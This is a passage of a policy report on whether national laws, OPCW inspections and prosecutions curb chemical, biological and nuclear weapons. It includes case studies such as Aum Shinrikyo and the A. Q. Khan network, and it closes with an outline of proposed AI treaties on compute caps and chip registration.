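The 40 per cent may be too low, because some cells are blank only because the state has no materials of that kind to secure. All three percentages may overstate control, because an old explosives act that nobody applies can earn the same mark as a fully staffed licensing system. The difference between 77 and 40 per cent is large enough that it probably reflects a real weakness in supervision, but it does not measure the exact size of that weakness.

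The figure for prohibitions is close to the OPCW's, since 153 of 193 is 79 per cent. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the matrix also covers biological and nuclear weapons, and its compilers draw on information that governments have given to other organisations. If a ministry described its law too generously to the OPCW, the same error could appear in both records.

The experts also need someone in each government to answer their questions. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) counted 157 states that had named a national point of contact for the resolution, leaving 36 that had not. By August 2025, only 39 states had submitted a voluntary action plan, in which a government explains which gaps it intends to close and how. Some had submitted more than one.

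### Biological weapons laws

Outsiders know least about national laws on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures have included a yes-or-no form on legislation since 1991, and the parties added biosafety and biosecurity to the form in 2011. A "yes" could refer to a detailed licensing act or to one clause in a public health law, and a reader has to obtain the text of the law to find out which.

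For decades, fewer than half of the parties submitted any confidence-building forms in a typical year. Since the early 2020s, more than half have. But a state counts as having submitted even if it only returns a cover sheet on which it declares nothing new, and readers must then look for its earlier forms. Many states also allow only other governments to read their forms.

No official body sorts parties to the Biological Weapons Convention by whether their laws are full, partial or missing, as the OPCW does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1540 matrices partly fill this gap because they cover biological weapons, but they rely largely on information from the same ministries.

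The Chemical Weapons Convention's better record owes much to its design. The convention requires states to inform the OPCW of their laws, its parties have agreed on a list of what those laws should contain, and a permanent staff follows up on what states report. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange forms, but they have not agreed on such a list.

### Why the gaps remain

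Governments seldom tell the OPCW that they object to having a chemical weapons law. OPCW lists more ordinary reasons for delay:

- other issues seem more pressing;
- an election replaces the ministers and legislators who understood the bill, and officials have to explain it again;
- ministries disagree about the law, fail to coordinate or do not know how far it has got;
- the officials who followed the bill leave, and nobody can find their records;
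- the country has no specialists who can draft technical rules on chemicals.

The governments giving these explanations have an interest in sounding willing to act, and "other priorities" can hide a decision to do nothing. But several of the explanations fit what happened to particular bills. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia each abandoned a draft and told the OPCW they would start again. As of July 2025, Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had either not begun a draft or not reported its progress.

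The OPCW helps states at each stage. Between February 2025 and February 2026, its lawyers commented on draft legislation from five countries. Two of them, the Netherlands and Uzbekistan, already had laws covering all the initial measures. In 2025 the organisation also held conferences in Namibia and Sri Lanka for states without full legislation.

Technical help may not be enough when a finished bill is waiting for parliamentary time. In July 2025 the OPCW invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to its headquarters for three days. The delegates presented a plan for passing their bill, and the country adopted the law two months later. This suggests that reaching legislators directly can help, but the OPCW reserves these visits for countries in the final stages of adopting a law, so the bill might well have passed anyway.

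## What inspections, outside indices and statistical studies show

Some evidence is independent of governments' accounts of their own laws. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant it describes, and the OPCW can compare one country's trade figures with another's. Outside researchers have also scored national controls and tested which kinds of state adopt them.

### How often inspectors visit

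At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) listed 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries, of which 5,072 were open to routine inspection. Inspectors made 200 visits that year.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
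| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspectors therefore concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals. If every plant in the last row had the same chance of a visit each year, about 73 per cent would go ten years without one.

In practice, sites are not equally likely to be inspected. The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites by risk assessment, and Schedule 3 and other plants at random. A site with plants in more than one category counts as inspected after a visit under any of them, so it should be selected less often afterwards. Inspections are short. In 2024, an inspection of an ordinary plant took about 8 inspector-days, and one of a Schedule 2 site about 18.

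The number of inspections depends heavily on funding and on whether inspectors can travel. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It carried out 200 in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK supports this return to the earlier level in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

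That plan now looks doubtful. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent the OPCW from completing the year's inspections. In November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

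### What inspectors find

Most of what inspectors find is poor paperwork. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, they recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three inspections were of plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. Eleven inspections (5.5 per cent) raised issues that needed further attention, compared with 23 in 2017 (OPCW 2018) and 13 in 2018 (OPCW 2019), out of 241 inspections each year. These totals do not separate minor issues, such as a missing logbook, from more serious ones.

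Inspectors seldom test chemicals. They took and analysed samples at six industrial sites in 2024, one in 2023 and none in 2021 or 2022. At the other sites they relied on records, interviews and what they could see. That is probably enough to notice that a plant makes twice what its government declared, but it is a weaker check on whether someone briefly used the same equipment for something else.

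A clean set of inspections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the OPCW had chosen its 200 sites entirely at random, would have noticed any diversion of chemicals to weapons, and found none. By a standard statistical rule, up to 1.5 per cent of the 5,072 sites, or about 76, could still have been diverting chemicals (at 95 per cent confidence). Assuming random selection and perfect detection makes the system look more reliable than it is, and the calculation leaves out undeclared plants.

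Only a challenge inspection could take inspectors to an undeclared private plant against its government's wishes, and no state requested one in 2017, 2018 or 2024. The inspection record is therefore good evidence of how carefully declared firms and their governments keep accounts, but it provides very little evidence about secret workshops.

Syria shows that deliberate omissions from a declaration can last for years even with inspectors in the country, although there the government was hiding the weapons, not a private firm. Under questioning from OPCW experts, the government amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. But 19 of the 26 problems the experts had raised since 2014 were still unresolved when the government fell in December 2024. By March 2026 the OPCW thought more than 100 locations might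 have been involved in the weapons programme.

### Late and missing declarations

Sixty-eight of the 88 states with 2023 activities to declare filed on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Ten of the other 20 were more than a month late. The number of late states peaked at 48 for 2003, fell to 8 for 2018, and rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due as the pandemic began.

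Diplomatic pressure seems to have contributed little to the fall in late declarations, at least in the short run. In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council formally asked all states to file on time. Between 34 and 44 states were late for each of the next five years, and the number did not clearly drop until the declarations for 2013.

These figures make governments look more punctual than they are. The OPCW treats a whole submission as timely if any part of it arrives before the deadline. It also closes each year's count on 31 December, so a state that files after that date isn't counted as late.

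Some states do not file declarations at all. Eight that had declared activities for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, and the OPCW asked whether the activities had stopped. Tonga had still not made its initial declaration, though it may well have nothing to declare.

The best-known delay was in the United States, which was a party from the day the convention took effect in April 1997 but filed its industry declarations only in 2000, about three years late. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the regulations telling companies what to report at the end of 1999. Until then, officials had no working legal means of collecting the data.

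Firms in other countries bore the burden of inspections while inspectors could not yet make routine visits to American commercial plants. British sites received eight inspections under Schedule 2 alone in 1998 and 1999, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The United States had the officials, lawyers and money to comply, so its delay is hard to attribute to a lack of capacity. It was late mostly because Congress and successive departments gave the work little priority.

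### Trade figures that do not match

When a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical crosses a border, both governments should report the shipment, which gives the OPCW two accounts of the same trade. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them, or 70 per cent, showed discrepancies. Eighty-nine states were involved.

Most of these mismatches probably have harmless causes. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries can record the same cargo in different years. Countries also collect figures in different ways. Britain, for example, has no minimum quantity for the data it gathers on these chemicals, so it may count small shipments that its trading partner ignores. But the number of mismatches makes a diversion easier to hide, because 30 tonnes that went missing between a seller and a buyer would be only one gap among several hundred.

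Declarations of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals match far more often. In 2023, the sending and receiving states both declared 28 of the 29 transfers, and only the receiving state declared the other. Officials can look into every case because there are so few shipments and each has a separate notice.

Complete laws also do not prevent these mismatches. As of July 2025, 63 of the 193 parties had not reported all the initial measures. Even if all 63 were among the 89 states with discrepancies, at least 26 states with a full set of laws still had them. The OPCW has responded mainly with training, including two workshops in 2025, in Oman and Mexico, where national officials discussed the problem with customs specialists.

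### Britain in 2025

The British record is unusually complete because the law requires the government to report to Parliament every year. Britain received five OPCW inspections in 2025, and none left any issues unresolved. Three were at plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one. The other two were at the defence laboratory at Porton Down, one at its Schedule 1 facility and one at the site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons.

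The number of inspections varies a good deal from year to year. Britain received ten in 2024, including three under Schedule 2, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). It received none under Schedule 2 in 2025. Countries with more chemical industry receive more inspections. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counted 22 in 2023 and 383 in total by June 2024.

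Fewer British organisations now make declarations. The number declaring production of unscheduled organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, and Schedule 3 declarations fell from 14 to none over the same period. Plant closures may well explain most of this, but some firms could also have stopped reporting. The number of smaller users and traders that supply data for the national totals fell much less, from 281 in 2004 to 253 in 2025, which suggests that the decline in declarations is not simply due to officials losing track of firms.

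The annual report does not give the number of firms British officials found that should have declared and had not, though that figure would settle more of this question than any other. OPCW inspectors check the firms on the government's list, but only the government can check whether the list is complete. A published count of the omissions it had found and corrected would be direct evidence that it was looking for them.

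### What outside indices add

Think tanks have tried to judge national controls without relying on governments' own descriptions. The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks about 200 countries and territories on their controls over trade in goods useful for making weapons. It scores them on international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect trade, the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement, with enforcement counting for more than treaty membership.

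This is a harder test than the OPCW's count of laws, which leaves out enforcement. A country such as Yemen could therefore do well on the OPCW's count and badly on this test, and both results could be correct.

The 2023 NTI Nuclear Security Index ranked the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how well they guard it against theft, and Australia came first. The score combines security measures, domestic laws and capacity, support for international norms, the amount of material and number of sites, and wider risks such as political instability.

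NTI concluded in 2023 that nuclear security was getting worse, even though states were still joining the amended nuclear material convention. NTI's conclusion is probably a better guide to danger than the official membership count, since a new party with no plutonium raises the count but hardly changes the risk of theft. But NTI's scores combine what a government does with what nuclear material it has. A country can improve its score by shipping its uranium abroad, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't make its regulator any better.

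Both indices depend on what their compilers can find out without the power to inspect customs sheds or reactors, so a government that publishes its regulations probably scores better than an equally careful one that keeps them secret. The compilers also use their judgement to choose the weights. A difference of a few places between two countries therefore means little.

### Which states adopt controls

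Statistical studies examine why some governments pass the required controls and others don't. One possible explanation is that a state lacks capacity, such as officials, expertise or money. Another is that it could act but lacks the political will, because it has other priorities or sees no benefit.

In *Complying by Denying* (2011), Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth compared many countries to test explanations of this kind for export controls. They found that states with stronger administrations were more likely to have developed the controls, which points towards capacity as the explanation. This fits the Resolution 1540 records, where bans are more common than rules for securing materials. If this is right, helping states with drafting and training should achieve more than criticising them.

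Capacity and will are hard to separate in such data, though. Rich countries have more officials, but they also tend to have more high-technology trade to protect and closer ties to the governments that promote these controls. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, but only as well as they are measured.

Capacity seems to explain a good part of the general pattern, but individual countries depart from it. Some poor states have reported complete chemical weapons laws, while some rich ones have not. The American delay of 1997 to 2000 happened because one of the most capable states in the world gave the work too little priority. Not every state that falls behind, therefore, needs training.

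These studies also inherit a weakness from the official counts. They explain whether a state has adopted controls, so even a perfect model of adoption would not show whether the controls stop anyone.

### Why nobody can count the attacks prevented

The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) argues that inspections and trade monitoring help to keep chemical weapons from terrorists by ensuring that nobody diverts scheduled chemicals to illicit uses. "Ensuring" is too strong, given how few plants inspectors visit and how many trade figures fail to match. It is plausible that these activities contribute to prevention, but the evidence offered is a list of inspections, courses and workshops, and nobody has a figure for diversions or attacks prevented.

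One reason is that attacks are rare. Suppose private groups would carry out a major chemical attack once every ten years on average, and that good controls would cut this to once every twenty. If the attacks come at random, the chance of a decade without one is 37 per cent with no controls and 61 per cent with them. A decade without an attack is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the controls work, which makes it weak evidence that they do. Even thirty years without an attack would be only moderately convincing, because there would be a 5 per cent chance of that with no controls.

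Comparing countries supplies more cases, but the countries with the strictest controls are not a random sample. States with large chemical industries have the most reason to adopt licensing and also have the most chemicals to steal. A simple comparison could therefore find more thefts where controls are strict, even if the controls prevented many others. The bias can also run the other way. Rich states tend to have both better police and better export laws, so their low theft rates might be due to the police rather than the laws.

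Differences in detection also distort the numbers, because only a country that inspects its warehouses will discover and report missing drums. Someone who gives up on a plan because a supplier asked for a licence leaves no record. When a trafficker moves to a country with weaker controls, the move may look like a success in the first country and a new problem in the second.

Governments could still measure something closer to prevention than laws or inspections. Undercover officials could try to buy a scheduled chemical without the right papers and publish how often sellers refused. Regulators could also count the suspicious orders that companies report to them. Neither figure would measure how many attacks had been prevented, but a rise in the refusal rate from 40 to 90 per cent would be better evidence that private actors faced real obstacles than the ratification of another treaty.

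## What failures and prosecutions show

Attacks, smuggling cases and trials show how controls worked on particular people. The best documented case is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, most of whose leaders stood trial.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga circle in 1984 and grew into a wealthy sect that recruited scientists. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. In *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency counts eight deaths in Matsumoto, and 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries in Tokyo. The sect had tried biological weapons first. In *National preparedness against biological threats* (2010), the Government of Japan describes attempts to spread botulinum in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, which killed nobody.

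Making a biological weapon was already a crime in Japan, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982 and passed a law to implement it that year. According to Pearson and Sims, Japan reported in 1992 that it had legislated on everything the new annual form asked about except import controls. By 2004, the law also let ministers order people who handled biological agents to report on their work, according to *Japan's report to the Security Council Committee* (2004). But ministers can order reports only from people they know about, and Aum had not told anyone what it was growing.

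Local environmental health officials came closest to finding out. In June 1993 neighbours complained of foul smells from Aum's building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* recounts that the officials asked to inspect its interior and members refused. The officials then took air samples outside and found no obvious danger to health. They were investigating a nuisance, and nobody seems to have connected the smells with the weapons law.

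The law on chemical weapons had a larger gap. Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but did not ratify it until September 1995. At the time of both attacks, no Japanese law specifically banned making or possessing sarin. Prosecutors later charged members who had worked on the sect's sarin plant with preparing to commit murder. That charge requires proof of a plan to kill, which police would have struggled to obtain from outside the compound.

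Police had other grounds for suspicion, though. Families had complained since 1989 that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting people, and a lawyer who opposed the sect disappeared with his wife and baby son in November of that year. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that in July 1994, two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, police went to investigate a strong smell near Aum's rural compound. Members refused them entry, and the police did not pursue the matter. By that autumn, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. In October the National Police Agency ordered soil tests, which found traces of sarin in November. Police still had not raided the compound when Aum attacked the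 subway four months later.

Takashi Kakimi, who headed the agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, told The Japan Times (2025) that he regretted not raiding Aum earlier. "We were completely behind," he said. Police were cautious because Aum was a registered religious corporation, and the warnings look clearer in hindsight. A ban on possessing sarin would have given them a simpler reason to search. But the lack of a ban explains only part of the delay, because once the police decided to act, they used other laws to arrest 398 followers by early September 1995, on charges from murder to traffic offences.

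Japan promulgated its chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the subway attack. The government probably moved so quickly because it already needed such a law to ratify the convention. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) requires a licence to make or use the most dangerous chemicals and forbids almost anyone else to possess them, so police no longer have to prove what an unlicensed holder meant to do. Holders must also report thefts and losses to the police. A separate act that year covered sarin and similar substances.

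Controls on pathogens took much longer. In November 2006, more than 13 years after the anthrax attempts, parliament was still debating rules on storing and transferring dangerous pathogens, according to the Government of Japan's *Actions, Measures or Other Steps That Japan Has Taken* (2006). Until then, a ministry sent an annual inquiry about 83 agents and toxins to about 600 companies. The inquiry could help officials track industry, but it would not have reached a sect that hid its laboratory.

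### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, Western governments had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts for Libya on board. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts under a contract arranged by B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's associate in Dubai.

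The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted that it did not know their real use. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exports of sensitive goods, so no licensing official had to ask who would use the parts. The authorities held Tahir without trial under a security law and released him in 2008. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted several of the network's other suppliers, partly because those countries already had export laws.

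Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540 required export controls. The act requires permits for exporting, trans-shipping and brokering listed goods. It also covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects they are for a weapons programme. This matters because a supplier can divide a machine into parts that look ordinary.

Pakistan acted sooner, passing an export control act in September 2004. The act covers nuclear and biological goods and technology, applies to Pakistani citizens abroad and allows prison sentences of up to 14 years. But Khan never stood trial. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him in February 2004, a day after he confessed on television, and Khan remained under house arrest until 2009.

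Khan's pardon left open whether Pakistan's government had approved his sales. The government maintained that it had not. If that is true, he fitted Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor even though he ran a state laboratory. If officials did approve the sales, Pakistan itself was in breach, and a law against private traffickers was the wrong remedy. A trial might have produced evidence either way. The 2004 act shows that Pakistan responded to the scandal, but it is weak evidence that a similarly powerful official would be prosecuted today.

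### Frans van Anraat

During the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. Van Anraat worked through a company in Switzerland and bought much of the chemical in the United States and Japan, so no single government saw the whole trade.

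Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was soon free and fled to Iraq, where he lived until 2003. Dutch police arrested him in December 2004, more than 16 years after his last deliveries. The Netherlands had passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, too late to cover his deliveries, so prosecutors charged him instead with complicity in genocide and in war crimes.

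In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009.

Frans van Anraat's conviction for assisting war crimes depended on Iraq having used mustard gas. Prosecutors had to connect his thiodiglycol with Iraq's weapons and show that he knew where it would end up. If Iraq had only stored the gas, there would have been no war crime for him to assist. Under a law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, helping anyone make a chemical weapon is an offence even if nobody uses it.

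### Larry Wayne Harris

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. He gave the name of a laboratory that did not exist. The company sent the bacteria, but its staff became suspicious when he telephoned about the delivery, and they alerted the authorities.

The American biological weapons law of 1989 still required proof that the accused wanted an agent for use as a weapon, and Harris said he was doing research. No federal law barred a private person from possessing plague, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud for lying to the supplier and received 18 months' probation.

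American rules on pathogens developed in two steps, each a response to the most recent case. In April 1996 Congress ordered the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. Under rules that took effect a year later, laboratories that sent or received listed agents had to register, but a laboratory that already held anthrax and never moved it did not. Congress closed that gap in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores.

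Even a much-revised statute can fail because of one detail. VERTIC reported in 2018 that an error in the American biological weapons law had caused prosecutors to lose their charges in a criminal case. Its newsletter recorded the correction to the law in February 2020.

### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond's case raised the opposite problem, because the weapons law seemed to cover too much. Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her best friend's child (Rietiker, 2014, *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*). She put toxic chemicals on the friend's doorknob and other property. The friend suffered one minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she pleaded guilty to two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. A judge sentenced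 her to six years in prison.

The act copied the treaty's general purpose criterion, under which poisoning a rival is not a permitted purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, on a literal reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime.

Roberts rejected that reading because the U.S. Supreme Court expects Congress to say clearly when it intends to intrude on the states' authority over ordinary crime, and the act contained no such statement. He also reasoned that an ordinary speaker would not call Bond's conduct chemical warfare, and that the treaty's drafters had been concerned with war and terrorism.

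Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the act plainly covered what she had done. He objected that the majority had replaced a clear definition with an uncertain one. His criticism is fair, since prosecutors now have to guess how serious a poisoning must be before the act applies. They can still use the act, however. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction under it of a man who had released a cloud of chlorine gas in an Arizona neighbourhood.

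The larger dispute was whether a treaty can give Congress power over matters it could not otherwise regulate. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court held that a law carrying out a valid treaty is itself valid. The New York Times reported that Roberts avoided ruling on the scope of this power by reading the act narrowly. Three justices would have held that the treaty power did not authorise Bond's prosecution. Congress might also have relied on its power over interstate commerce, but *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* notes that the federal prosecutor had given up that argument.

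Other federations face a similar problem, because the central government usually signs treaties while states or provinces control many of the subjects those treaties cover. Australia's High Court has allowed the federal parliament to legislate on almost any subject to carry out a treaty. In Canada, however, under a 1937 ruling, a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over provincial subjects, so the provinces may have to pass the laws themselves.

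Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, none of these arrangements excuses a breach. A federal government can reduce the risk of a breach by specifying which local acts its statute covers and by relying on more than one constitutional power. It can also leave some offences to its states if their laws are adequate. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a penal ban but does not specify which level of government must enact it, so Pennsylvania's assault law could help fulfil the American obligation. The federal government would then need to know what all fifty states prohibit.

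### How often courts apply these laws

Governments report their laws much more systematically than their prosecutions. The OPCW counts chemical weapons laws every year, and *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) finds a clear increase in penal laws on biological weapons since Resolution 1540. No official body seems to publish a similar count of trials. VERTIC has tried to fill this gap with a February 2022 brief by Thomas Brown on how courts enforce the laws implementing the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, and with a newer database of cases. The database relies on public sources and voluntary submissions (VERTIC, *About the database*), so it probably misses cases heard in secret or not reported in a widely read language.

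The known cases suggest that courts rarely apply these laws. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974 and obtained the first conviction under it in November 2014. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *National Enforcement of Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, a London graphic designer had acquired the toxin abrin, mainly to poison her mother. She could have received life imprisonment, but the court took her mother's abuse of her into account and sentenced her to three years. According to a Marquette University law blog, writing after *Bond*, US prosecutors charge few people under the chemical weapons act.

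Some cases are closer to what the treaties' drafters feared. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf convicted a man of making ricin for a planned terrorist attack and sentenced him to ten years in prison. His wife received eight years in a separate trial. Prosecutors charged the man with both a weapons offence and preparing serious violence, so they did not have to rely on the weapons law alone.

An American case shows how much lighter a sentence can be than the maximum a treaty law allows. In 2018 police arrested a former congressional candidate who had tried to buy polonium online from an undercover FBI agent. Prosecutors first charged him with an offence that was created for the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and carries up to life imprisonment. They dropped that charge in a plea agreement, and he was convicted instead under the law implementing the physical protection convention. The judge sentenced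 him to time served and two years' supervision.

Regulators can also enforce the rules against lawful institutions without a criminal trial. VERTIC's newsletter reported in 2021 that Princeton University had been fined for exporting pathogens without a licence. A count of convictions would leave out this fine, although it may be a better test of whether licensing works than a family poisoning. The totals also depend on which crimes researchers include. Binder's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* (2025) describes a separate database for criminals with no terrorist motive, whose cases researchers would otherwise have left out, and Bond's case would belong in it.

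These histories are good evidence of how controls fail, because trials and inquiries reveal who knew what and when. They show, for example, that Japan's police had evidence they did not use, and that no law required Malaysia's officials to look. They are much weaker evidence of whether the laws that followed would have prevented the same events. Japan has had no repeat of the 1995 subway attack, but it also arrested most of Aum's leaders, and no one can separate the effect of the arrests from that of the new licences.

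## What AI treaties and treaty drafts would require of states

Japan banned sarin only after Aum Shinrikyo had used it, and Malaysia began to control exports of sensitive goods only after the Khan network had bought centrifuge parts there. AI treaty drafts are meant to get states to control developers before a comparable disaster happens. One AI treaty already exists, but it is mainly about human rights and had not entered into force by late October 2026. The strictest duties are in proposals by researchers, not governments.

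### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a remedy for harm.

Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to a company acting for a public authority, for example by running a benefits system for a ministry. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

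The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations. The European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in its territory. Norway will also apply them but named no law. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any, and that wording is about as loose as the Biological Weapons Convention's "any necessary measures". The United States and Britain have signed the convention but made no declaration.

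The convention leaves out much of what stricter treaty drafts address. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law, and it does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train a very capable model for months before most of the convention applied.

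Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). China has not signed. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and no other signatory had done so by late October. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The convention would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if all four ratifications came in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

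### The main drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was an early proposal to ban the largest training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote a much more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until the risks are under control. Their agreement would set up an Executive Council, initially with only the United States and China as members, and a technical body to run inspections.

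In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes regulating large training runs instead of banning them. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without adequate regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips.

All three set their thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The H100 in the table is a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

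| Duty of the state | 2023 compute-cap treaty | 2025 superintelligence agreement | Secure Chips plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban training above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations; 10²³ for further training of older models | No fixed ban, but regulators might refuse approval |
| Supervise training above | 10²¹ operations | 10²² operations | 10²⁶ operations, rising over time |
| Declare chips | Amount and location of "large concentrations" | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Registry with a unique number for each advanced chip |
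| Admit inspectors | Rules to be negotiated later | Continuous monitoring, plus challenge inspections | Audits of data centres, later inspections |
| Punish developers | "Appropriate measures" of enforcement | Penalties for forbidden research | Sanctions, and loss of access to chips |

The first two bans would cover models that already exist. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the limit. Miotti would have states prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems, so a company that kept a copy of GPT-4 would break the law as soon as its government implemented the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They would restrict only large-scale further training of these models and let people keep using them, since anyone can download many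 of them. That rule seems more workable, because a state cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Between the two thresholds, Miotti would leave licensing to each state. A developer would have to show its government that it follows safeguards such as risk assessments, information security rules and outside audits. Scher and colleagues would give the licensing decision to foreign inspectors. This goes further than the chemical weapons regime, in which OPCW inspectors check a commercial plant but do not decide whether it may operate.

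Under the draft treaty, states also would not have to prove what a developer intended, because unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Similarly, exceeding the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals is a breach whatever the purpose.

Both cap drafts are weakest on punishment. Under Article IX of the 2025 agreement, each state must have an agency that penalises "restricted research", such as work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips, and must pass any statutes this requires. No similar clause covers a company that exceeds the compute limit or hides its chips. The state must "ban and prohibit" such training but could punish it with only a small fine. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires penal legislation for everything it forbids, and one more sentence in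 the draft would add the same requirement.

### One training run, from chips to penalty

Suppose Canada has joined the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. A Canadian company owns 256 H100 chips, worth about $8 million at 2025 prices, and wants to train a new model using 5 × 10²³ operations. At the speeds the draft's commentary assumes, the training would take about 23 days.

1. **Registration.** The cluster is well above the 16-chip limit, so it must be in a facility that Canada has declared. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, Canada must send the technical body a register with the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. If the company wants to move chips or buy more, Canada must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

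2. **Monitoring.** Canada must accept continuous checks on how the company uses the chips. These could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of electricity use and repeat runs of the company's declared work. If the technical body cannot verify the chips' use, the company must switch them off.

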